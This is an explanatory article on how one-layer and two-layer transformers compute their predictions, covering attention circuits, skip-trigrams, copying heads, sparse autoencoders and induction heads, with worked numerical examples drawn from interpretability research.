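# One-layer transformers as a testbed for understanding language models, and their distance from GPT-3

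## What is a one-layer transformer, and why study one?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Most language models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, and they normally have many layers stacked in sequence. A one-layer transformer has only one. It writes poor text and has little practical use, but it is small enough to analyze in detail. Researchers train one-layer transformers in the hope of learning how transformers in general turn text into predictions.

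Their field is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a network's weights and activations to work out what computation it performs. Weights are the numbers fixed by training, and activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with behavioural study, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, likens the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Anyone who has the model can inspect every weight and record every activation, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean.

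### From a sentence to a prediction

The model receives the unfinished sentence "The dog chased its" as tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, this vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. A token is often a whole word and the space before it, but less common words can be split into several tokens. In one of their examples, "Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". The four words in "The dog chased its" make four tokens, and at the last one the model has to predict the fifth.

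The model looks up each token in a table, the embedding, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every entry in the vocabulary. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, each vector has 128 numbers. At this stage the vector for "its" is the same in every sentence, so it contains no information about the dog or the chase.

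That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps updating at each token position. Every later part of the model reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector of the same length. The stream does no processing itself, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel.

The attention layer comes next and is the only place where information passes from one position to another. Its several attention heads work in parallel. At every position, each head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. At "its", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position up to and including its own, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the query. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights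 that sum to one. Suppose the weights are 0.7 on "dog", 0.2 on "chased" and 0.1 on the rest. The head adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at "its". The stream at that position now holds information about a dog as well as about the word "its".

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. In the model of Bricken and colleagues, it multiplies the 128 numbers by a matrix to get 512, adds a constant to each, and replaces every negative result with zero (ReLU). Each of the resulting 512 values is one neuron's activation. A second matrix turns them back into 128 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

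The cut-off at zero lets a neuron respond to a combination of tokens. Suppose the token "its" raises a neuron's input by 1, a mention of a dog earlier in the sentence also raises it by 1, and the constant is −1. The neuron then outputs 0 if only one of them is present and 1 if both are, which no sum of separate contributions from the two tokens could do.

Finally, another matrix, the unembedding, converts the residual stream at "its" into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2 for "tail", 1 for "owner" and 0 for "the", the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

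In training, the right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.4 if the token was "tail" and 1.4 if it was "owner". Giving 50,000 tokens equal probability would produce a loss of 10.8. Training adjusts all the matrices in small steps to lower the average loss over a large body of text. Bricken and colleagues used 100 billion tokens of a public dataset called the Pile. If a neuron responds to dogs or possessives, it does so because that lowered the loss, not because anyone instructed the model to track them.

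With x₀ for the embedding and U for the unembedding matrix, the whole model comes to three lines:

x₁ = x₀ + attention(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + MLP(x₁)

logits = U x₂

Multiplying out the last line gives U x₀ + U attention(x₀) + U MLP(x₁). Every logit is therefore a sum of three contributions, one directly from the present token, one from the attention heads and one from the neurons. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each part uses it. Barez and colleagues make the same simplification.) GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and alternates attention blocks with MLP blocks, so each block's input includes the outputs of all earlier blocks.

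The additive form suggests a simple experiment called ablation, which means removing a component, or setting its output to zero, and seeing how the model's predictions change. If zeroing one neuron cuts the probability of "tail" from 0.67 to 0.30 in the example sentence, the neuron contributes to that prediction. Bricken and colleagues zero the entire MLP layer to measure how much it lowers the loss in total, which gives them a figure to compare any partial account of the layer against. They also subtract a single direction from the neuron activations, let the rest of the model run, and record the change in the log-likelihood of every token in the passage.

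A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one because another component may perform the same function. Elhage and colleagues face the same difficulty when reading weights directly, since a head may have a weight of zero for some pattern only because another head already handles it.

### Reasons for starting small

Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs. They wanted to find simple algorithmic patterns, and ways of describing them, that they could later apply to larger and more complex models. A pattern is much easier to find in a large model when researchers already know what it looks like. A one-layer model has few steps between the input tokens and the output logits, and a person can read both, so a researcher can follow a pattern all the way from input to output.

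The group left out the MLP layers partly to study attention heads in isolation, because these raised problems that had not come up in earlier work on vision models. It had also had much less success with MLP layers, and it called the omission a major weakness of the work.

Two years later, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied the missing part, the MLP layer. Their paper calls a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Without the MLP layer, one can multiply the model's matrices together and describe the result in terms of tokens, without interpreting the vectors in between. The ReLU in the MLP layer prevents this. Applied to the sum of 1 and −1, it returns 0, but applied to each number separately, it gives results that add up to 1. The contributions of different tokens therefore can't be separated. Examining every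 possible activation vector isn't feasible either, because the number of vectors grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

The researchers looked for features, which are directions in the space of the 512 activations that each represent one property of the input. They suspected that the model stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. To recover the features, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few active features from a large learned set called the dictionary. They gave three reasons for doing this on a one-layer model.

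One reason to study a one-layer transformer is that a small model probably has fewer features to find, so a dictionary of modest size might cover them all. Smaller dictionaries also take less compute to train, which matters when a group has to try many settings before the method works. An autoencoder that learns 4,096 features from 512 neurons, the size the researchers examined most closely, needs about 4 million weights. They estimated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron would need about 20 billion for a single 10,000-neuron MLP layer of a deep model. Even in the one-layer model, though, they kept finding new and rarer features as they enlarged the dictionary to 131,072 features, or 256 per neuron, and they took this as a sign that they had not found them all.

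Another reason to study a one-layer transformer is that it takes little compute to overtrain, meaning to train on far more text than its size would seem to call for. The model Bricken and colleagues studied had 131,072 weights in the two matrices of its MLP layer and was trained on 100 billion tokens. They hypothesized that such long training might lead the model to store its overlapping features more cleanly. Because training took little compute, they could also train a second transformer with the same data and settings but a different random starting point, and check whether the same features appeared in both.

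The remaining reason, and the one with the most consequences, concerns the logits. Write a for the list of 512 activations. The autoencoder approximates it as

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active on the present token. The MLP layer's output matrix W and the unembedding U then carry a to the logits. So the first feature adds f₁ × (U W d₁) to them. The part in brackets is a fixed list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a researcher can compute it from the weights without running the model on any text. Double the feature's activation and its push on every token doubles too. The relation is approximate because layer normalisation rescales the stream before the unembedding, by an amount that depends on everything else in it.

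Elhage and colleagues observe that in a deep model this shortcut exists only for the last MLP layer. A feature in layer 10 of a 96-layer network feeds into 86 more layers, each with its own non-linear steps, and its effect on the output depends on all of them. A one-layer model has only one MLP layer, so the shortcut works for all of its MLP features.

This gives the researcher an independent check, because the autoencoder learns only from the activations, not the logits. If a feature that is active on Hebrew text also raises the logits of Hebrew characters, that is evidence that the model uses the feature to predict text, since nothing in the method forced the two to agree. Without this evidence, the feature might only reflect that Hebrew text is statistically distinctive.

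Bricken and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that results from a one-layer model are less likely to generalise to models with more layers. In the one-layer model, neurons feed into the logits through a linear map, which can pick out only information encoded as directions that add up. Training therefore has good reason to encode information that way, which makes linear features more likely in this model than in others. In a deeper network, a later MLP layer could use information stored in a form that no single direction captures.

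Findings from one-layer transformers may also apply to deeper models. Researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with several layers, including one with six, and found interpretable linear features there too. This is evidence that deeper models contain some linear features, but it doesn't show how much of the models' computation those features account for.

Later evidence has not settled how far the linear hypothesis holds. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts correspond to directions, from a strong version, in which all of them do. They support the weak version by citing the success of simple linear classifiers trained on activations, of steering models along single directions, and of sparse autoencoders at scale. Their evidence against the strong version includes representations that rely on non-linear transformations and features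 spread over several interacting subspaces. They regard linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Studying a one-layer transformer is a poor way to find out which settings those are, because its design favours linear features.

### Three uses of a small model

Researchers use small models for three purposes, often within a single paper, and a result can be strong evidence for one purpose but weak evidence for another.

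Researchers can study a one-layer transformer to explain that model itself. Their claims are then only about this model, so its distance from GPT-3 doesn't affect whether they are true. The explanation does need to cover the model's workings and be confirmed by causal tests. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, divides reverse engineering into decomposition (breaking the network into parts), description (saying what the parts do) and validation (checking those descriptions).

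Bricken and colleagues set three criteria for a decomposition into features. A person should be able to say when each feature is active, the feature's effect on the output should fit that description, and the features together should explain a significant part of what the MLP layer does, as measured by the loss. Only the third criterion concerns the model as a whole, since a dozen hand-picked features could meet the first two.

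Even when an account covers the whole model, people can disagree about whether it amounts to understanding. Elhage and colleagues hold that their account of the one-layer attention-only model leaves no algorithmic mystery, but they concede that this is like understanding a giant linear regression, which has far too much in it for anyone to keep in their head.

A small model can also be used to test a method, which is how Bricken and colleagues describe theirs. Such a test needs a way to tell a right answer from a merely plausible one, and an ordinary one-layer language model offers none, because nobody knows its true features beforehand. The group worked around this partly by trying the autoencoder on artificial toy models whose features they already knew, so they could check directly whether the method recovered them. They call these trials crucial to their early progress.

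The group also ran a control on the language model itself. It shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained transformer, which preserves the overall distribution of the weights but destroys the structure learned in training, and then applied the same method. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the group could make little sense of the others. So the autoencoder would not extract the trained model's richer features from just any network that processes the same text.

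A method also has to work when other researchers use it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the project, trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer model with open weights. In a comment published with the paper, he reported that the core results seemed to replicate and that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable.

Some researchers now try to build language models with known features, so that they can check whether interpretability methods find them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. They limited how many neurons in each MLP layer could be active at a time, which pushes the neurons to specialise. They then measured how closely the directions learned by two methods matched those of the neurons. A transcoder, which learns to predict the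 MLP layer's output from its input, scored 52.6% higher than a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs only the output.

This comparison is more precise than any that an ordinary model allows. But the neurons are used as a reference because they turned out to be easy to interpret, scoring 43% better on an automated measure than those of a conventional model with the same loss. Nobody chose in advance what they should represent. Methods may also rank differently on a network trained in the usual way than on one trained to be sparse.

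Finally, researchers can use a small model to form hypotheses about large ones, which was the main purpose of Elhage and colleagues. Evidence from the small model alone cannot establish these hypotheses. Bricken and colleagues found that many features of their transformer reappeared in its twin, but the twin had the same architecture and training data, and they call the result "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". Researchers must still find the corresponding component in the large model and show, by ablation or a similar intervention, that it has the same function.

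Elhage and colleagues reported that large models contain attention heads analogous to some they had found in their toy models. This makes it credible to study small models as a way to understand large ones, but it does not show how much of a large model's behaviour those heads explain. Negative results are even less informative about large models. Some mechanisms need an earlier layer to prepare information for a later one, so their absence from a one-layer transformer is no evidence about whether GPT-3 has them.

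## What does attention alone compute in one layer?

Without its MLP layer, a one-layer transformer computes its logits from the current token and the output of its attention heads. To separate the two, Elhage and colleagues begin with a model that has no attention heads either.

### A model with no layers

Such a model goes straight from the embedding to the unembedding. Write the present token as t, a list of about 50,000 zeros with a single 1 in that token's place. With W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the unembedding matrix, the whole model is one product:

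T = W_U W_E

T has 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns. Multiplying it by t picks out the present token's column, which lists a score for every possible next token.

This zero-layer model makes the same prediction after "Barack" wherever the word appears. Suppose that in the training text "Obama" follows "Barack" 90% of the time and "and" follows it the other 10%. If the model gives "Obama" probability q and "and" probability 1 − q, its average loss after "Barack" is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q). This loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.33 at q = 0.9 and 0.47 at q = 0.99, and its minimum is at exactly q = 0.9. With more than two possible next tokens, the loss is likewise lowest when each predicted probability equals the frequency in the text. The best T therefore stores the logarithm of how often each token follows a given token, up to a constant in each column that softmax cancels. These frequencies are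 called bigram statistics because they concern pairs of neighbouring tokens.

In practice T only approximates them. The group's models typically use vectors of 768 numbers, so W_E and W_U have about 77 million weights between them, while T has 2.5 billion entries. Every column of T is therefore a weighted sum of the same 768 columns of W_U.

### One path for each head

Each head in a layer of attention heads adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ to the residual stream at position i, where xⱼ is the vector at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that the head at position i gives it. The single matrix W_OV = W_O W_V can replace the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O because they always act one after the other.

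The unembedding multiplies the whole stream, and each xⱼ is simply W_E tⱼ. Multiplying out the brackets gives, for a model with one head,

logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_U W_OV W_E) tⱼ

A model with twelve heads has twelve such sums, each with its own A and W_OV. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting the path expansion, because each term follows one route from the input tokens to the logits. The term W_U W_E tᵢ is the direct path, which bypasses the heads. It has the same form as the zero-layer model, but it no longer has to store all the bigram statistics, since the heads predict some of them too. They find that the direct path often covers pairs that don't follow from any general grammatical rule, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

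The expansion is exact apart from layer normalisation, which is easy to handle in a model this shallow. The normalisation before the attention layer acts on each token's embedding separately, so one can apply it to the whole embedding table in advance. The normalisation before the unembedding rescales all the terms at a position by the same factor, so their relative sizes do not change.

The attention weights still need an expression in terms of tokens. The query is W_Q xᵢ and the key is W_K xⱼ. With W_QK for the product of W_Q transposed and W_K, and leaving out the division by a constant,

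score(i, j) = tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) tⱼ

and softmax turns these scores into the weights Aᵢⱼ.

Each head thus reduces to two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier one, and so determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives how much an attended token would add to each next-token logit if it received all of the head's attention. This division is now standard in introductions to the field. For example, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents W_QK and W_OV as the units through which a head reads from the residual stream and writes to it.

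The models add positional information to the vectors just before computing queries and keys, but not values, so position enters only the QK circuit. A few heads rely heavily on position, including one that attends almost entirely to the current token or the one before it.

Softmax is the only non-linear step left between the tokens and the logits. To remove it, Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention weight, then runs again with those weights held fixed. Each logit is now a weighted sum with one contribution per token. In the earlier sentence "The dog chased its", a head gave "dog" a weight of 0.7 and "chased" 0.2. If the OV circuit has an entry of 3 from "dog" to "tail", 1 from "chased" to "tail" and 0 from the other words, the head adds 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3 to the logit of "tail". If "cat" replaces "dog" and has an entry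 of 2, the head adds 1.6, and the drop of 0.7 would be the same whatever the other words were. In an ordinary run, the swap might also change the attention weights.

### Reading skip-trigrams from the two tables

An entry in the QK circuit links the current token B to an earlier token A, and an entry in the OV circuit links A to a next token C. If both entries are large, the head raises the probability of C whenever B is the current token and A occurs earlier. Elhage and colleagues call the pattern "A … B C" a skip-trigram. They describe the one-layer attention-only model as a bigram model combined with several skip-trigram models, one for each head.

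To find skip-trigrams, the group picks an earlier token and lists its largest entries in each table. One skip-trigram is "Israel", then "K", then "nes", the start of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Others depend on how the tokeniser splits text. For instance, it merges runs of spaces into single tokens, so one token can show how far a line of code is indented. Many of the patterns are obscure, so the group recommends typing a candidate into a search engine and looking at the suggested completions. The examples in the paper are selected, but the group also published unselected lists of the largest entries for several models.

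The search has a weakness on the QK side because scores in different rows can't be compared directly. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in the row for the present token "in" would not change its attention weights. A score of 8 in that row may therefore mean less attention than a score of 4 in the row for "at". The group knows of no clearly right way to put the rows on a common scale.

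### Copying

Most of these heads use most of their capacity for copying. An attended token raises its own logit and, to a smaller extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK circuit limits this to places where the copied token could plausibly come next. Once "lambda" has appeared in a document, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again, particularly after the dollar sign and backslash that introduce a symbol in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The group regards this as a very primitive form of in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt its predictions to the preceding text.

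Some heads also copy words that the tokeniser splits, such as "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph, which becomes "R" and "alph". Copying the single token " Ralph" from earlier in the text would give the wrong result after "R", so the head attends from "R" back to " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". It relies on an association specific to these three tokens, learned in training, and does not compare spellings. A name that was rare in the training text would have no such association. This behaviour resembles that of an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the present token and predicts what followed it, but an induction head needs a second layer.

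Elhage and colleagues count the copying heads using the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, which avoids reading its billions of entries. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M multiplies by a number λ, called its eigenvalue, so Mv = λv. Here v is a weighted combination of tokens. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. Most such combinations have both positive and negative weights, for example with singular words weighted positively and plural ones negatively. Attending to a singular word then raises the logits of other singular words and lowers those of plural ones.

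A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and the group checked that its models start out this way before training. After training, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues, and reading through the expanded weights gave the same impression. One way to put a number on the imbalance is the formula that Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, uses:

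Σ λᵢ / Σ |λᵢ|

It equals 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, −1 if all are negative, and about 0 if they balance. The calculation takes little compute even for a huge table. A typical head in these models works with vectors of 64 numbers, so at most 64 of the eigenvalues differ from zero. The products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so we can reorder the matrices and compute these eigenvalues from a 64 × 64 matrix.

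The test can still mislead. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, and the diagonal of the OV circuit holds the effect of each token on its own logit. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average, but an individual token can still lower its own. In an invented vocabulary of two tokens, suppose attending to "cat" adds 5 to "cat" and −2 to "dog", while attending to "dog" adds 4 to "cat" and −1 to "dog". The eigenvalues of this table are 3 and 1, so it gets a perfect score of 1, yet attending to "dog" makes "dog" less likely. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat the statistic as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

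They are also unsure what should count as copying. In slightly larger models they often see heads that carry over gender, number or tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb endings. Such a head copies something, though not particular tokens. Because the test uses only the OV circuit, it doesn't measure how often a head attends to the tokens it would copy, or how much the copying lowers the loss.

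With a small enough vocabulary, one can check the diagonal of the OV circuit directly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 attention-only models with one layer and one head to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. In these models, the position-independent part of the OV circuit has only 64 × 64 entries. For every number above about 7, the largest entry in its row was on the diagonal, and the other entries were on average about 22 lower. These heads copy the numbers they attend to, though the task requires little else.

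### The error that one head cannot avoid

A head stores a skip-trigram in two tables, one for the pair A and B and one for the pair A and C, so no entry depends on B and C together. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay".

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 when the present token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at", and that its OV circuit has entries of 4 from "keep" to "mind" and 3 from "keep" to "bay". Multiplying weights by entries gives the head's contribution to each logit:

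| Present token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "at" | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The head correctly raises "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". After "at", it favours the wrong word, "mind". Different weights would not fix this, because changing an attention weight rescales a whole row of the table and changing an OV entry rescales a whole column. The ratio between "mind" and "bay" is therefore the same in both rows, here 4 to 3, and the head can't bring a wrong entry to zero without bringing a right one to zero too. The group calls these errors bugs and finds them frequently in the expanded weights. It supposes that the trade is still worthwhile for the model overall, but it did not measure how much the bugs increase the loss.

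Other parts of the model can partly correct these errors. The direct path could cancel both exactly by lowering the logit of "bay" by 1.5 after "in" and the logit of "mind" by 1.6 after "at". But the direct path depends only on the current token, so it would make the same correction in "The ambulance parked in bay 4", where it would cut the odds of "bay" by a factor of about 4.5.

Two heads together can avoid the error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes small one-layer models trained on artificial sequences, in which several skip-trigrams began with the same token. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers did not yet know how this worked. *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains the algorithm and reports that two heads can handle many such patterns with zero loss.

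For the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", a predicting head attends from the present token to itself. It adds 4 to "mind" at "in" and 4 to "bay" at "at", whether or not "keep" came before. A cancelling head attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then adds nothing. If "keep" is absent, the cancelling head attends to the present token and subtracts the 4 that the predicting head added. As a result, the right word gains 4 only when "keep" is present, and "keep in bay" gains nothing.

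Trained models divide the work less neatly, with each head handling some of the patterns. Anthropic asks readers to treat both notes as informal, preliminary results. Still, the algorithm makes it hard to read skip-trigrams off the weights. In the cancelling head, the OV entry from "keep" to "mind" is zero, and the predicting head doesn't attend to "keep". A search for large entries would miss "keep … in mind", although the model predicts it perfectly.

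### Competition for attention

The cancelling head works because softmax makes attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others. The skip-trigram description leaves this out. Suppose "keep" has a score of 4 and four other tokens have a score of 0. "Keep" then receives 93% of the attention. If we add a sixth token with a score of 8 and an OV column full of zeros, the share of "keep" falls to 2%. The sixth token adds nothing to the logits itself, but it removes nearly all of what the head would otherwise have added. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that each weight depends on all the tokens up to the present one, but they don't account for this when they discuss skip-trigrams.

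Because of this competition, one-layer attention-only models can compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Consider a model that reads "very" or "not", then "good" or "bad", then a colon, and must output a plus sign for praise ("very good" or "not bad") and a minus sign for criticism ("very bad" or "not good"). Suppose each word adds a fixed amount to a score, and the model outputs a plus if the score is positive and a minus if it is negative. The two phrases of praise together use each of the four words once, so the four amounts must add up to more than zero. The two phrases of criticism also use each word once, so the same total would have to be less than zero, which is impossible.

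Two heads solve the task. The first attends to "not" if it is present and adds nothing; otherwise it attends to "good" or "bad" and adds to the matching sign. The second does the same with "very" in place of "not", except that it adds to the opposite sign. The path expansion describes this model correctly because the equation contains the real attention weights, but the equation can't be reduced to a list of three-token patterns with fixed effects.

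Adhikari makes a similar claim from a trained model. The original task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. Adhikari reduced it to six-token sequences, with six names and 60 possible sequences, and trained attention-only models on all of them. A one-layer model with one head divided its probability about equally between the two names, while one with two heads was right every time. One of the two heads attended to both names in the opening clause and raised the scores of both. The other attended to the repeated name and the correct one, and its output pointed mostly towards the correct name and away from the wrong one.

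Adhikari holds that skip-trigrams could not have solved this task, but that is true only if they ignore position. Each occurrence of a name would then change its score by the same amount, so a name that occurs once could never score above both a name that occurs twice and a name that does not occur. A sum that takes account of position can solve the task by adding 1 for each name in the opening clause and subtracting 1 for the name in the main clause, which gives the right answer 1 and every other name 0. So the perfect accuracy alone doesn't show that the model goes beyond skip-trigrams. The attention patterns are better evidence, because the second head shifts its attention within the opening clause depending on which name comes up again, and a fixed list of skip-trigrams would not capture that shift.

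### Is this full understanding?

Elhage and colleagues' comparison with a giant linear regression suits the OV circuit well. A regression coefficient is the change in the prediction when one variable rises by one and the others stay the same. An OV entry is the change in one logit when one token receives all of a head's attention instead of none. OV entries also share a weakness of regression coefficients. If two tokens nearly always appear together, training can divide their joint effect between them in almost any proportion, so neither entry is very informative alone.

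The QK circuit fits the comparison less well. With a score of 4, "keep" may get nearly all of the attention in one text and almost none in another, depending on what else the text contains. Understanding the score's effect therefore requires knowing which tokens tend to occur together, and the weights do not contain that information. The group's statement that all the parameters can now be understood in terms of tokens is better supported for what a head writes than for where it attends.

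The expanded tables are also very large. Each has about 2.5 billion entries, and a model with twelve heads has 25 of them, counting the direct path. That makes over 60 billion numbers, some 800 times the model's roughly 79 million weights. The expansion makes every number meaningful, but a reader would still want a summary. The eigenvalue test is one attempt at this, and the group openly says it has no settled method.

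Gross and colleagues measured how good a summary of a model is by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for models that pick the largest of four numbers. A better understanding of the model should allow a shorter proof. Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs requires no understanding of how it works. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the true average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that splits the model into its direct path, QK circuit and OV circuit, and checks each exhaustively, needs about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. For this model, the path expansion reduces the number of operations by a factor of about four million, and the guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points below the true accuracy.

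In the QK circuit, the attention score rises by about 1.24 with each step up in the number, whatever the present token, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40. This simple pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest in the matrix. Yet the shorter proofs, which take about 2 million operations, could guarantee an accuracy of only about 70%. The small irregularities that remain in each matrix have no structure that the researchers could describe, so a short proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, though they almost never do when the model runs.

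These models had a vocabulary of 64 and a single task. In language models, the difficulty lies mainly on the QK side, and later work at Anthropic has not removed it. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported preliminary results from an 18-layer transformer. They found signs that where a head attends and what information it moves are linked, so analysing the two separately loses something. They consider why models attend where they do to be the core remaining problem. In their example, a model answering a multiple-choice question has to attend to one of the listed answers. The OV circuit can account for how that answer gets copied to the output, but the reasoning is in the choice of which answer to attend to.

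## What can two layers do that one cannot?

In a one-layer attention-only model, a head's attention depends only on the tokens and their positions. A head in a second layer can also use what the first layer added to the residual stream. In "The dog chased its", for example, the vector at "its" may already hold information about the dog when it reaches the second layer. If second-layer heads did not use these additions, a two-layer model would be equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads.

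### Three ways of combining heads

Elhage and colleagues use the word composition for a later head's use of an earlier head's output. There are three kinds, which *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines by the matrix that reads what the earlier head has written:

- Q-composition: the later head's query matrix reads it.
- K-composition: the later head's key matrix reads it.
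- V-composition: the later head's value matrix reads it.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. To see how, write x for a token's embedding and h for what one first-layer head has added at the same position. The second layer reads x + h, so its attention score from position i to position j is

(xᵢ + hᵢ)ᵀ W_QK (xⱼ + hⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + xᵢᵀ W_QK hⱼ + hᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + hᵢᵀ W_QK hⱼ

The first term is the table of token pairs from the one-layer model. The second comes from K-composition, the third from Q-composition, and the fourth from both together. Since hⱼ is a weighted sum over all tokens up to position j, the score can now depend on tokens at positions other than i and j.

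V-composition changes what the later head moves. If one head carries information from position 3 to position 7 and a second carries it from 7 to 12, the pair acts like a single head from 3 to 12. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. A two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has 24 ordinary heads and 144 virtual ones, and each virtual head adds a path to the sum that gives the logits.

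### The induction head

Small two-layer models use composition mainly for induction heads. In the text "A B C A", where each letter is a token, B followed the first A, so a model that continues the pattern should predict B next.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the token identities that the first layer copied.

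| Position | Token | Mark from the first layer | Does the mark match the query A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | no |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" | no |

The match is at position 2, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit copies the token at that position, B, and raises B's logit. This is K-composition, since the first layer's output enters through the keys. If a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0, position 2 receives 99% of the attention. In a 500-token text with one match, it would receive only 45%, so the score for a match has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length to keep the same share of attention.

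A single layer fails at the step where the head finds position 2. Without the mark, the score of position 2 depends on the token there, the present token and their positions, but not on the token before B. In "A B C D A" the right answer is B, while in "C B A D A" it is D. The second, fourth and fifth tokens are the same in both texts, so a one-layer head gives B the same score in both, and does the same for D. The ratio between their attention weights is therefore also the same, so the head can't favour B in one text and D in the other.

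The copying heads of a one-layer model work around this with learned associations. For example, after an earlier "Ralph", the token "R" makes "alph" more likely. An induction head needs no such association, because it checks whether tokens match, whatever they are. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Statistics from the training text could not help there, but the induction heads still attended to the token that came next in the earlier copy.

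*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no MLPs, are enough to implement an induction head. In its construction, the first layer needs only position to find the previous token, and the second needs only to compare tokens.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes another route, through Q-composition, for two-layer attention-only models. A first-layer head finds the earlier A and copies its position, and the second-layer head uses that to form a query for the next position. This works only if the residual stream contains positions, which it doesn't in the models of Elhage and colleagues.

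### One two-layer model in detail

Elhage and colleagues looked for composition in the weights of a trained two-layer model. For K-composition between a first-layer head and a second-layer head, their measure is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV belongs to the first head, W_QK to the second, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is large if the later head reads from the directions in which the earlier one writes. The group subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes.

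The published diagram showed only one kind of composition, between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were induction heads. The group later found a bug in the software behind the diagram. Because of the bug, the software had computed something closer to a test for induction heads than a general measure of composition. The corrected diagram is less simple. It still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

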